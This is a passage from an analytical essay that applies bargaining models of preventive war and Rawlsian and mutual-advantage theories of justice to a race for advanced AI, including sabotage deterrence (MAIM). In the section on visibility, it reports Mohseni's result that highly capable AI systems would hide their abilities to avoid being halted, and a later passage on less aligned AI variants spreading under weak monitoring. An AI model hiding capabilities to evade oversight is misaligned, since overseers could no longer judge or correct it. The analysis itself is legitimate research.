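The left side is what the declining state loses over all later periods because of its decline. On the right, 1 − p is the difference between all of today's stake and the share that state could expect from fighting, and (1 − δ)c is what it saves by delaying the cost of fighting by one period.

With δ = 0.9, p = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the condition becomes 9D > 0.45, or D > 0.05. A state with a 60% chance of winning therefore attacks if it expects that chance to drop below 55%.

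Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will drop to 40%. Attacking now is worth 5.5 to it, and waiting is worth at most 4.15. Both sides would still prefer some deals to a fight. If the declining state received 0.56 in every period, it would have 5.6 in total and the rising state would have 4.4, which is more than the 3.5 the rising state would get from fighting at the same cost. But after the shift, the rising state could keep the peace by offering only 0.35, so nobody would believe its promise of 0.56.

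Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack. Even if a leading AI power promised never to attack anyone, its rivals would therefore still have a reason to act.

### Patience and the cost of conflict

Patience makes conflict more likely in this model, because a patient state cares more about the bad terms it will face later, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma patience makes cooperation possible. With the same p and c, the fall in power has to exceed 0.24 to cause conflict if δ is 0.7, but only about 0.02 if δ is 0.95. If δ is 0.5, no fall is large enough to cause conflict.

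Raising the cost of conflict helps only slightly at first. Increasing c from 0.5 to 3 moves the threshold only from 0.05 to about 0.08, because a costlier fight also lets the rising state offer less later. Once c reaches 5, the declining state never attacks, because a fight is then worth no more than the whole of today's stake. Nuclear weapons may well make open war this costly, but they do much less to raise the cost of covert sabotage.

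Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects to treating the cost of fighting as a one-off, because very patient states would find any such cost trivial compared with an endless stream of benefits. In Powell's version, fighting permanently destroys a share k of the stake, and the declining state makes the offers. If both states are very patient, the declining state fights only if its chance of winning will fall by more than k / (1 − k). This threshold is 0.11 if fighting destroys a tenth of the stake and 0.5 if it destroys a third. If fighting destroys half or more, no fall is large enough to cause war.

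Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than what the two sides would jointly save by not fighting. The same mechanism appears in models of coups and long civil wars, so it is not specific to states.

### What the condition assumes

Four of the assumptions correspond to possible remedies.

| Assumption | Remedy that relaxes it |
|---|---|
| The whole shift happens in one period | Slow the shift so that power moves in small steps |
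| The rising side can give up no more than today's stake today | Share benefits in advance |
| Nothing the declining side receives today strengthens it later | Give it assets that the other side cannot take back |
| Nobody can enforce promises about later periods | Find a third party to guarantee them |

The derivation also assumes that the rising side makes every offer. If the declining side made the offers after the shift, and a fight would also subtract 0.5 from the rising side's payoff, the threshold would triple to 0.15. A real say in later decisions therefore has some value, provided that the rising side cannot abolish it. The derivation further assumes that both sides know p, D and c, and that a fight settles the matter for good. Neither assumption is likely to hold in AI, where rivals can hide what their models do and a sabotaged project can start again.

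### An experiment on the dark side of the future

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested the prediction about patience on 72 students, split evenly between two versions of a game. One player offered a partner a share of a resource worth 1. If the partner refused, both players lost 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the resource for all remaining rounds. The proposer's chance of winning that lottery rose from 0.3 in the first round to 0.7 in all later rounds, so the partner was the declining side.

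The chance of another round was 0.7 in one version and 0.3 in the other. At 0.7, the model predicts that the partner will refuse any first offer, even an offer of everything. At 0.3, it predicts that the proposer will offer 0.73 and the partner will accept.

Each student played 11 others once and then played them all again. The table shows how often students refused first offers the second time through.

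| First offers | Long future | Short future |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 63% | 51% |
| 0.5 or more | 61% | 45% |
| 0.7 or more | 61% | 35% |

The difference across all offers could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the difference for generous offers is much clearer (p < 0.01). The difference across all offers appeared only with experience, since refusal rates were nearly equal the first time through (54% and 55%).

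The students' behaviour was still far from the all-or-nothing pattern that the model predicts. More than a third accepted generous offers when the future was long, and about a third refused them when it was short. Some of the other refusals with a short future made sense, because offers averaged only 0.63. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but it can't be used to estimate how often a government would act on it, particularly since a refusal in the experiment cost 20 cents and a government's refusal can lead to war.

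### From 1914 to a race for advanced AI

Historians have often found preventive motives behind wars. Fearon quotes A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger. Fearon does not think this fear produced the war by itself, but it probably made German leaders more willing to risk one.

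*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the main source of danger. Such a race might shift power unusually far and fast if AI systems took over the research that improves them. A lead of a few months could then become decisive before the two sides could renegotiate.

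Some possible concessions in AI would also change who is stronger. Fearon describes a similar problem from 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin apparently wanted in order to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A state that closed its frontier AI programme in return for guaranteed access to a rival's models would be in a comparable position, because it would have given up its means of responding if the rival cut off access.

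In Powell's analysis, the sides can agree on a long series of concessions without fighting if each one shifts power only slightly. The danger is a single concession that shifts power a great deal. States could therefore trade access, computing power and limits on training in stages, so that neither side gives up most of its leverage at once.

An advantage from striking first can also undermine agreements. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings cannot help them, because the one who is betrayed may not survive to retaliate. Powell notes that a state that talks instead of striking gives this advantage to its opponent, which shifts power. In AI, the advantage would be large if sabotage could stop a project only before it reached a certain stage.

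### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning the motive for preventive action into a deterrent, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains the reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can undermine its rivals' security, or loses control and endangers everyone. Rivals are in danger either way, so they would threaten to sabotage the project, and the threat might be enough to stop it.

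The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, however, the rival acts before the project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that MAIM therefore needs neither retaliation nor certainty about who carried out the sabotage.

The proposal presents some form of sabotage as something states would do anyway, and is meant to make it less dangerous. States would discuss what kinds of development they consider intolerable, begin with mild interference and escalate in known steps, and let one another see enough of their projects to avoid panic. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals saw it as a bid for dominance.

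Fearon's model suggests why a standing threat of sabotage might prevent an attack. If the declining side could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no reason to fight now. The threat of sabotage could serve as that commitment, but only while the rival's project remains vulnerable. If a state expects to soon lose its ability to intervene, it again has a reason to attack now.

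Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI), divides the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
- If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
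- If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgements, but they show how a strategy can look plausible at each step and still be unlikely to work as a whole.

### Visibility, thresholds and escalation

A state can only deter activity it can detect. Jason Ross Arnold and a group led by Iskander Rehman of RAND, a US research organisation, warn that a sudden advance could surprise rivals, or that poor intelligence could lead them to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence creates these dangers and that transparency would reduce them.

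The first part of this reply is right, but the threat of sabotage may make projects harder to detect. Mohseni proves that if people would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable, and such systems are not too common, every highly capable system will hide its ability as long as hiding it is easy enough. A state that expects sabotage once its models pass a certain level has much the same incentive to hide what they can do. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that heavy protection would reveal a belligerent intention, but a state might protect its models just as heavily because it feared theft.

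Better information does not always ease tensions either. Powell observes that in the 1930s Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew more certain of his aims. A rival that learned exactly how far behind it was might decide it had to act immediately.

The main threshold in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis argues this stage might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the transition at months to years. They add that deterrence can work without a precise threshold, as it apparently has against cyberattacks on the US power grid.

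Delaney raises a different problem, that a leader can approach the threshold in small steps, none of which seems worth a confrontation. This problem has since become more pressing. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, largely due to AI, suggests a gradual change with no obvious point at which to object. An ambiguous threat can still make a leader cautious, but it also makes it easier for the two sides to disagree about whether anyone has crossed the threshold.

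Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so an attack on it may look like the start of a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that early, limited interference would show the target that it had crossed a line, and that an opaque race would be more dangerous. Delaney adds that starting small would leave time to negotiate. All this depends on the target reading the first interference as a warning, but the target could also see it as preparation for something worse, especially if the two states were already in a crisis over Taiwan.

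Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter states. If a state would lose its programme whether it stopped or was sabotaged, it would gain nothing by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less risky methods.

That answers the claim that MAIM is useless, but the objection shows that a threat alone is not enough. The target also needs to be better off if it complies, which is Schelling's point about assurances. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also agree to limit its own, and this mutual slowdown would give the United States a reason to stop.

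Even successful deterrence can be expensive to maintain. In a 1953 letter quoted by Powell, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to last only for some years, until states can adopt arrangements they can verify. If they never did, each state would have to keep watching its rivals and preparing to intervene, and might eventually prefer to end the contest.

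### What a model of humans and AI systems implies for states and firms

Mohseni's paper is about humans and AI systems, but some of its results also apply to states and companies. Those results require only that two parties can affect each other's payoffs and that their agreement depends on what each would get without it.

Bargaining power here includes patience, speed and the ability to commit. As the stronger party's bargaining power approaches its maximum, the weaker party gets only what it would have without an agreement or the minimum it needs to keep contributing, whichever is larger. This holds even if the stronger party depends completely on the weaker one. A country that supplies something essential to a leading AI developer may still get poor terms.

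A supplier gets the worst terms when the developer can buy the same thing elsewhere. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply an input, competition drives each down to what it would get without a deal, however much the buyer needs the input. If ten countries have suitable sites for data centres, each has little leverage alone, but they could gain some by negotiating together. A single country that controls a chokepoint could also have leverage.

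Both parties can also lose when the growing one cannot commit to future terms. In Mohseni's model, the weaker party can halt the other's growth before it becomes independent, and does so if it expects worse terms afterwards. Suppose a chip-making state gets 40 out of 100 from supplying an AI power. With more chips, the AI power could raise the total to 150, but it would then need the supplier less and give it only 30. The supplier therefore withholds the extra chips and keeps its 40. If the AI power could commit to giving the supplier 45, it would get 105 instead of 60, and both would gain.

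Unlike Fearon's declining state, this supplier can refuse instead of fighting. Companies and governments can do the same by withholding computing power, a permit or a licence, so the commitment problem can waste large gains even if nobody attacks.

Two other parts of the paper do not carry over. Mohseni finds that once an AI system is independent of humans, they stay as well off as before only if it is almost perfectly aligned with them. This depends on the AI having goals that can always use more resources, which need not be true of a company or a state. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni treats the people who control it as the second party, and the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else, which the result does not establish.

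The paper also shows that less aligned AI variants spread unless monitors punish them reliably enough. This result assumes that variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, which states do not do. The paper also assumes, without proof, that AI systems will become independent as the stronger party. Whether the United States, which relies on Asian factories for its chips, will become independent remains an open question.

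### Slowing the shift

In the example where the declining state's chance of winning drops from 60% to 40%, a sudden drop leads to an attack. If the chance falls by four percentage points in each of five periods, the two sides can avoid an attack. To do so, the rising state must offer the declining state 91% of the stake in the first period and still 75% in the fifth, after which the offer can fall to 35%.

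Slowing down therefore gives a rising state time to compensate its rival, but does little good if the rising state keeps the benefits to itself. The actual slowdowns are also very short. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would gain a few weeks, which is hardly enough time to spread a decisive shift in power over several rounds of negotiation.

### Sharing benefits in advance

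Sharing can also work without a slowdown if enough of it comes early. In the same example, attacking is worth 5.5 to the declining state and waiting is worth at most 4.15, so it needs another 1.35 now, on top of the whole of today's stake. A promise to share the income from superintelligence after winning the race does not count, because the winner would have reason to break it.

The leader may find it hard to pay so much early, because most of the benefits do not exist yet. It would have to use its current wealth or offer things it already has, such as access to models, medical advances or computing power. Payments may also fail to satisfy a state that fears for its survival. Delaney thinks China would take large risks to protect its sovereignty, which a share of the leader's profits would do little to secure.

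### Assets that the other side cannot take back

An asset that pays a steady return can replace a large advance payment. In the example, an extra 0.15 in every period after the first would be enough. But this works only if the declining state would keep the asset in a conflict. Otherwise, the rising state can reduce its other offers by the same amount, leaving the declining state no better off.

Shares in an American company would probably fail this test for China, because the US government could freeze them. Advanced chips in China would do better, though they need software and replacements. The leader could not take back a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) after handing over a copy, but the copy would soon lose much of its value if the best models kept improving.

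Assets like these can also reduce the shift in power by strengthening the declining side. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to give away or limit some of its new strength, since this can save it from attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Tingley cites Thomas Chadefaux's theoretical result that bargaining over the distribution of power can eliminate the commitment problem, and lists such bargaining among the remedies that still need laboratory testing.

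Sharing AI capabilities with a rival may be the remedy that best fits the problem and the one leaders will like least. A government that regards its rival as dangerous will be reluctant to make it stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that widespread access to AI able to hack systems or design viruses would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A shared veto over a few uses, or joint control of computing power, would spread less capability, but the stronger side could also take it back more easily.

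### Third-party guarantees

In the example, a guarantor that could make the rising state give its rival half the stake in every later period would prevent the attack, provided the rising state also gave up all of today's stake. Even an uncertain guarantee could work. If the rising state promised 0.6 of the stake and would otherwise give 0.35, a 60% chance of enforcement would be enough.

When AI developers operate under the same government, a court can hold one to a contract even after it has become much stronger than its partner, though antitrust law limits what competing developers can promise one another. No comparable authority can enforce an agreement between the United States and China. A group of other states could threaten to withhold markets or supplies, but a country with a decisive lead in AI might no longer need either, which would make the threat ineffective.

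Delaney considers whether the leader could bind itself through its own technology. The United States could instruct its AI systems not to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a successor without this restriction. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint. China would also need a way to confirm that every powerful American system had the restriction.

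Mohseni's result on halting suggests making such commitments early, because the terms of a guarantee depend on how much power each party has when they negotiate it. Early on, a leader is also less sure of staying ahead and may want the same protection for itself.

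## Fair terms between unequals in political liberalism

A rising state could remove its rival's reason for preventive action if the rival trusted it to keep its promises even when nobody could punish it for breaking them. Self-interest cannot support that trust, but a sense of fairness might. Political liberalism is the view that people with conflicting outlooks can share fair terms of cooperation without agreeing on ultimate values. John Rawls, who developed this view, thought that people who accept terms because the terms are fair will keep them even after becoming strong enough to impose others.

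### Rawls's test for fair terms

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) starts from what he calls the fact of reasonable pluralism. People in a free society hold conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, and their disagreement does not show that some of them have reasoned badly. Evidence and competing values are hard to weigh, so sensible people reach different conclusions. The same difficulties probably cause much of the disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI is.

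Citizens who disagree in this way need terms of cooperation that do not depend on any one doctrine. Rawls calls citizens reasonable if they offer one another fair terms and act on them even when this means sacrificing some of their own interests, provided that others accept the terms too. This goes further than the conditional cooperation of a self-interested player, who stops cooperating when it no longer benefits them.

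Under the criterion of reciprocity, citizens may propose terms only if they think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens, and not as people who are "dominated or manipulated, or under the pressure of an inferior political or social position".

A signature is therefore weak evidence that terms are fair, because a weak party may sign out of fear. Terms also aren't fair just because the weaker party understands the stronger one's reasons. Rawls's example is Michael Servetus, a theologian whom the authorities in Geneva burned for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why the reformer John Calvin wanted him dead, but he could not reasonably have accepted Calvin's reasons as a free and equal citizen. Rawls thinks arguments for slavery, or for giving the vote only to property owners, fail for the same reason.

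Suppose a leading AI developer proposes that all developers slow down by the same amount, which would preserve its lead. If it argues that everyone needs time for safety work, a company in third place could reasonably accept. If it argues that the world is safer with the current leader in front, that company could understand the argument but could hardly accept it, since every developer could claim the same about itself. A pause that applies to whichever company fails a safety test is easier to defend, because the company proposing it may be the first that has to stop.

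Terms can pass the test even if some people think other terms would be better. Rawls expects citizens to disagree about which terms are best and to accept a majority decision as binding if all sides have argued reasonably. He applies the test both to a constitution and to the laws made under it. Similarly, an export control law might be fair to AI companies even if a particular order made under it is not.

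### A truce and a principled agreement

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, explains that the usual example of a modus vivendi, or truce, is a treaty between two states with opposed interests. Sensible negotiators draft it so that both states can see that neither would gain by violating it. Each then complies out of self-interest, including an interest in being known for honouring treaties. But each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense, and may do so when conditions change. A self-enforcing agreement is a truce of this kind.

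In an overlapping consensus, people with different outlooks support the same principles for their own moral reasons. One person's religion might teach toleration, another might follow the philosophy of Kant or Mill, and a third might regard political values such as equal liberty as sufficient reason in themselves. In such a consensus, unlike a truce, each group would go on supporting the principles if it became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler had a duty to repress heresy, so any toleration between them would have ended once one side was strong enough.

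A principled agreement would solve the commitment problem if a rising state's rival knew that the state was sincere. A state that kept fair terms for their own sake would go on giving its rival the agreed share after the shift in power, so the rival would have no reason to attack. But an insincere state would make the same promise, so the promise alone would not show the rival that the state was sincere.

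Rawls thought that a truce could develop into a principled agreement. As Basu (2021) describes his argument in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, citizens first set up democratic institutions because they prefer them to civil war. If the institutions work well for long enough, people get used to compromise and learn to trust others who visibly do their part. Eventually they support the institutions on principle.

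AI companies might go through something similar if they exchanged incident reports and admitted outside evaluators for several years. But that process is slow, and the balance of power in AI could change before the process gets very far.

### When self-interest is enough

Rawls claimed that an agreement based only on self-interest cannot be stable when power shifts. Basu disputes this using formal models of democracy in which every citizen is self-interested. In these models, losing parties accept an election result because they expect to win later, and winners respect limits on their power because they will someday be out of office.

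Such a democracy lasts only if its rules limit what those in power can do and citizens expect to be better off under the rules than without them. Citizens must also defend the parts of the agreement that benefit others, and they will do so only if they expect others to do the same for them. An AI company acting on this principle would object if a regulator bent the rules against one of its rivals.

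A simple calculation shows how much depends on taking turns. Suppose a safety rule costs whichever developer is ahead 3 units a quarter and is worth 5 to whichever is behind. A developer that expects to lead for a share q of the time gains from the rule on average if

5 × (1 − q) > 3q,

which means q must be below 62.5%. Developers only a few months apart might well meet this condition, if they are patient. A developer that expects to stay ahead permanently would not.

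Basu's argument is therefore convincing for ordinary changes of power, in which the current leader may later fall behind. Basu also accepts that an unexpected change can destabilise the agreement by making it worth less to some of its members. A decisive lead in AI would be an extreme case, because the leader would no longer expect to need the rule's protection. Rawls's distinction matters most in that situation.

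### Extending the theory to states

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) applies his theory to relations between countries. He writes of "peoples" because he thinks states, as traditionally understood, are unsuitable parties to a fair agreement. Such states claim a right to go to war for their interests and to treat their own populations as they like, whereas peoples accept limits on both.

Rawls derives the principles from a thought experiment called the original position, in which representatives choose rules without knowing certain facts about those they represent. In the international version, they do not know how large or strong their own people is. Representatives of liberal democracies choose principles first, and then representatives of decent non-liberal peoples consider whether to adopt the same ones. An earlier essay with the same title, Rawls (1993), follows the same two steps.

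The principles are mostly familiar from international law. Peoples are equal parties to their agreements, and they must keep their treaties, refrain from intervening in one another's affairs and go to war only in self-defence. They must also honour human rights and help societies whose circumstances prevent them from establishing decent institutions.

Hiding each people's strength removes the advantage a powerful country has in ordinary bargaining. A representative who did not know whether their country made the world's most advanced chips or none would be unlikely to agree that chip-making countries could cut off the others at will. The book similarly concludes that peoples who did not know the size of their economies would agree on fair standards of trade, and that the wealthier ones would not form cartels.

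Rawls distinguished five kinds of society, and he did not think every country should have to become a liberal democracy. He imagined a Muslim country, Kazanistan, that is not liberal but is peaceful, respects human rights and consults its population through a system of representative groups. He argued that liberal peoples should treat such a country as a member in good standing of international society.

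| Kind of society | Description | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal peoples | Reasonably just constitutional democracies | Full members |
| Decent peoples | Not liberal, but peaceful; respect human rights and give citizens a substantial political role | Full members |
| Outlaw states | Refuse to comply with the shared principles | Others may defend themselves against them |
| Burdened societies | Lack the conditions for a liberal or decent government | Others owe them assistance |
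| Benevolent absolutisms | Respect human rights but give people no meaningful political role | Not full members, but may defend themselves |

Many liberals would doubt that China respects human rights as the theory requires of a decent people. If they are right, the most important agreement between states on AI would fall outside the part of the theory that describes cooperation among full members. Rawls (2005) writes in *Political Liberalism* that citizens with unreasonable doctrines can abide by a constitution only as a truce. By the same reasoning, an agreement with a state that is not decent would need inspection and penalties, even if its terms were fair.

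Dependent states with working democracies are not burdened societies, so the duty of assistance does not entitle them to frontier models. They would have to base their case on fair terms of trade or on treaties.

Rawls relies heavily on the observation that constitutional democracies do not go to war with one another. This is encouraging for relations between the United States and its allies, but countries at peace can still treat each other unfairly. The US export order of June 2026, for example, hurt allied governments too, though nobody expected a war over it.

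Catherine Audard describes two opposing objections to the theory. Some critics think it tolerates too many restrictions on human rights in non-liberal societies, while others, including the philosopher John Gray, think it imposes a liberal model on cultures that may not accept it. *The Incoherence between Rawls’s Theories of Justice* points out that Rawls gives representation only to liberal and decent peoples and denies equal standing to the rest. This exclusion is a serious limitation for AI, since an accident in a country outside the agreement could harm everyone.

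### Justice as mutual advantage

Theorists in a rival tradition hold that rules of justice are terms that self-interested parties accept because each does better with them than without them. This account does not depend on the strong being reasonable, but it can give them a reason to comply only if they have something to gain.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak ever to "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people's dealings with them, and the creatures could have no property. He added that Europeans, believing themselves similarly superior to American Indians, had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity in dealing with them.

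In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan built a theory of the state from a model of anarchy in which people divide their effort between producing goods, stealing from others and defending what they have. This settles into a "natural distribution" that reflects each person's abilities and strength. Everyone could gain by agreeing to stop fighting and spend the effort saved on production. But the agreement starts from what each could hold by force, and Buchanan acknowledged that it might resemble a contract for slavery, in which the weak work for the strong in return for slightly more than they would have had in anarchy. If relative strength changes later, the newly strong will want to renegotiate.

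Suppose a powerful state could seize everything a small state has, worth 5, but would lose 1 in the fighting. Conflict would leave the small state with nothing and the powerful state 4 better off. A truce would avoid the loss of 1. If the two states split that saving equally, as they would under Nash's rule, the small state would keep 0.5 and hand over 4.5. Its share is half the loss it can inflict. If better weapons reduced that loss to 0.1, the small state would keep 0.05. Hume's creatures, who can inflict no loss, would keep nothing.

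David Gauthier tried to avoid this result in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by changing where the bargaining starts. Before bargaining, each party must give up any advantage it gained by making others worse off than they would have been without it. In the example, the small state would have had 5 without the powerful state, so it keeps 5 and the two bargain only over what they can add by working together. The same rule would lead to an equal split in the earlier example, where a threat left a small state worse off than it would have been alone.

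Gauthier argued that a party forced into a bargain has no reason to keep it willingly once the force is gone. In his story, masters who find coercion burdensome free their slaves in exchange for a promise of continued service, and the former slaves soon see no reason to provide it. But this gives a strong party a reason to offer fair terms from the start only if it needs willing service and would find force burdensome. Gauthier conceded that, between unequals, one party may benefit most by coercing the other, and that his theory then gives it no reason to refrain.

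Gauthier's starting point is also hard to identify for a company and its government. Without the United States government, Anthropic would have faced no export order, but it would also have had no courts to enforce its contracts. Nobody can say with much confidence what the company would be worth then, so the two sides could accept Gauthier's rule and still disagree about what it requires.

In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the philosopher Brian Barry distinguished justice as mutual advantage from justice as impartiality. Under mutual advantage, people agree because each expects to gain, so the terms must reflect how well each would do without an agreement. Under impartiality, people want to act on terms that others could reasonably accept, so the terms do not depend on who would do better in a fight. Rawls's criterion of reciprocity fits the impartiality account.

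| Approach | Where the terms start | What a party that can neither help nor harm others may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | Rough equality of power | Gentle treatment, but not justice |
| Buchanan | What each could hold by force | Nothing that others want to take |
| Gauthier | What each would have had in the others' absence | What it already had, but no share of any gains |
| Barry's impartiality | What each could reasonably accept as an equal | The same consideration as anyone else |

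Barry regarded the treatment of the powerless as a decisive objection to theories of justice as mutual advantage. If the strong can take everything, a theory based only on what each side gains provides no ground for calling this unjust. A weak party might still do well if a strong one happened to care about it, but its protection would then come from generosity rather than mutual advantage.

### Does fairness give a strong party a reason?

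Rawls's argument has the opposite weakness. It defines reasonable people as those who keep fair terms even when they would gain by breaking them, but this definition gives a state or company that doesn't want to be reasonable no reason to become so. Rawls partly accepts this. He writes that political liberalism does not engage those who see politics as a contest of friend and foe or as a struggle to win the world for the whole truth.

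The theory may also presuppose some equality of power. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls followed Hume in saying that questions of justice arise among people whose abilities are similar enough that none can dominate the rest. Barry objected that this condition conflicts with impartiality, because the weak need justice most when others can dominate them. Barry seems right about what the weak deserve, but his objection does not show that the strong will provide it.

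Political realists such as Gray and Bernard Williams make the broader objection that political theory should begin with the need for order among people in conflict, rather than with moral principles they are unlikely to agree on. On this view, a truce between the United States and China that prevents an AI disaster would be a considerable achievement, and asking both to act from shared principles would only delay it.

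Rawls answers an earlier realist, the historian E. H. Carr, who blamed utopian thinking for some failures of British and French policy before the Second World War. Carr mainly attacked the belief in a natural harmony of interests. Rawls regards this belief as wishful thinking by powerful politicians, as in Winston Churchill's remark that the fortunes of the British Empire were inseparable from those of the world. Carr thought political judgement should be a compromise between power and morality. Rawls replies that power would then determine the compromise, so principles must limit power from outside.

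That shows why a purely realist standard is unsatisfactory, but not how the limits would take effect. Realists themselves, however, have trouble doing without moral standards. Alessandro Ferrara argues that defenders of a truce are reluctant to say that stability always matters more than justice, and eventually bring values back in. Williams, for example, held that people's acceptance of a government does not justify its power if that power produced the acceptance. This is close to Rawls's condition that people's acceptance of terms must not result from others dominating them.

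The best practical argument for fair terms is that stable agreements need willing support. Rawls takes it as a fact that democracies last only if a substantial majority of politically active citizens freely supports them. An AI agreement similarly depends on researchers and engineers being candid, and they may hold back if they think the terms are unjust. But this gives the strong party a reason to be fair only to people whose support it needs. An agreement between AI powers could survive the resentment of most dependent states, just as a democracy can survive the resentment of a small minority.

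A strong party may also contain people who want to be able to justify what they do. Barry thought this wish was common and could move people to act against their interests. It probably has some influence in AI companies, where staff can leave or protest, and in democracies, where officials have to defend their decisions in public. That influence is limited because other people in the same organisations want to win.

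### Companies and states are not citizens

Rawls describes citizenship as a relation that people enter only by birth and leave only by death, and in which they share ultimate political power as equals. Little of this applies to a company, since its founders can dissolve it or move it abroad and its customers can leave. A company also has no right to an equal position in the market, so a developer that falls behind has no valid complaint merely because a rival has become stronger.

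Rawls also holds that only judges, officials and candidates for office have a duty to give public reasons, and only on fundamental political questions. Companies belong to what he calls the background culture of civil society, where the duty does not apply. A president who signs a safety commitment with AI executives might therefore have to give the public reasons it could accept, while the executives would not. This division is uncomfortable when companies help to write the rules. Rawls warned that corporate and other organised interests distort public discussion through campaign contributions, and he called for public financing of elections.

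It seems better to apply the criterion of reciprocity to the people whom companies and states affect. A slowdown might be fair to Anthropic and OpenAI but unfair to hospitals that lose access to better models, or to countries where an AI accident would do the most damage. If companies matter only because of the people they affect, an agreement between two companies isn't fair merely because both are satisfied with it. A government can likewise accept terms freely, as an equal, and still impose the burdens on citizens who had no say.

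### Liberal institutions as a way to make promises

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democracy are the best institutions for governing a future with advanced AI, including one in which people and AI systems settle much of space. Their case rests mainly on what these institutions achieve, even when the people in them are selfish, which makes it closer in this respect to Basu than to Rawls.

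The strong can have trouble making promises that the weak believe. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite faces a poor majority that could revolt this year but may be unable to next year. The elite would rather share its wealth than face a revolt. But the majority knows that the elite will stop sharing when the danger has passed, so it revolts while it can. If the elite gives everyone the vote, the majority can set taxes itself in later years. Taking the vote away would need broad consent or a coup, which makes the elite's promise to keep sharing much easier to believe.

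This is a domestic solution to Fearon's commitment problem because it gives the weaker side lasting control over future decisions. States have no common electorate that could serve the same purpose. The nearest equivalent would be a shared body that votes on dangerous AI projects, but a state with a decisive lead could leave it.

AI systems might enforce a deal if the parties built its terms into the systems' goals. Goldstein and Salib see no clear reason why parties would want such strong and long-lasting commitments when they already have contracts, elections and legislation. That may be true within a democracy, but a rising state and a declining one share no such institutions. A commitment that neither could later undo might therefore suit them, if both could verify it.

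Goldstein and Salib are also less worried than many others that one institution could gain permanent control. They point out that no institution has ever had uncontested economic and military dominance, and ask why the many groups in a liberal society would agree to create one that did. But a leader that could defeat the others would not need their agreement. Elections, courts and separate branches of government can stop this inside a country if they act early enough, but they have no authority over a foreign rival.

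### Niceness and boundaries

In the essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how to treat agents with different values. Clippy is an imaginary AI system that wants only to make paperclips and would kill everyone to make more. Carlsmith calls an agent "nice" if it gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. A nice agent that woke up among weaker aliens would not kill them, even if it could get away with it and saw no value in their way of life.

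Liberal societies also rely on boundaries, such as rights over one's body, home and property, within which people may do things others find pointless. Carlsmith imagines a group of law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips. They grow richer through honest work and trade, until analysts predict that within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined. Carlsmith stipulates that they will keep respecting everyone else's rights. Their dominance might still waste most of the future's resources, but Carlsmith thinks competing with them is very different from resisting an invader and does not justify the same use of force.

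The essay is about humans and AI systems, but the example applies equally to a state pulling ahead in AI. A rival that objects to that state's values may compete with it and defend itself if attacked. But if the rival sabotages the leader only because it dislikes what the leader would do with its wealth, the rival becomes the aggressor. Carlsmith warns that the more value differences people treat as grounds for violence, the more they commit themselves to either violence or making everyone the same.

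Carlsmith stipulates that the growing group will keep respecting other people's rights, but a declining state does not know whether its rival will. Even if it did, it would still fear the terms it would have to accept later. Niceness would therefore reassure it only if the rising state were also willing to give it a fair share and could show that it was.

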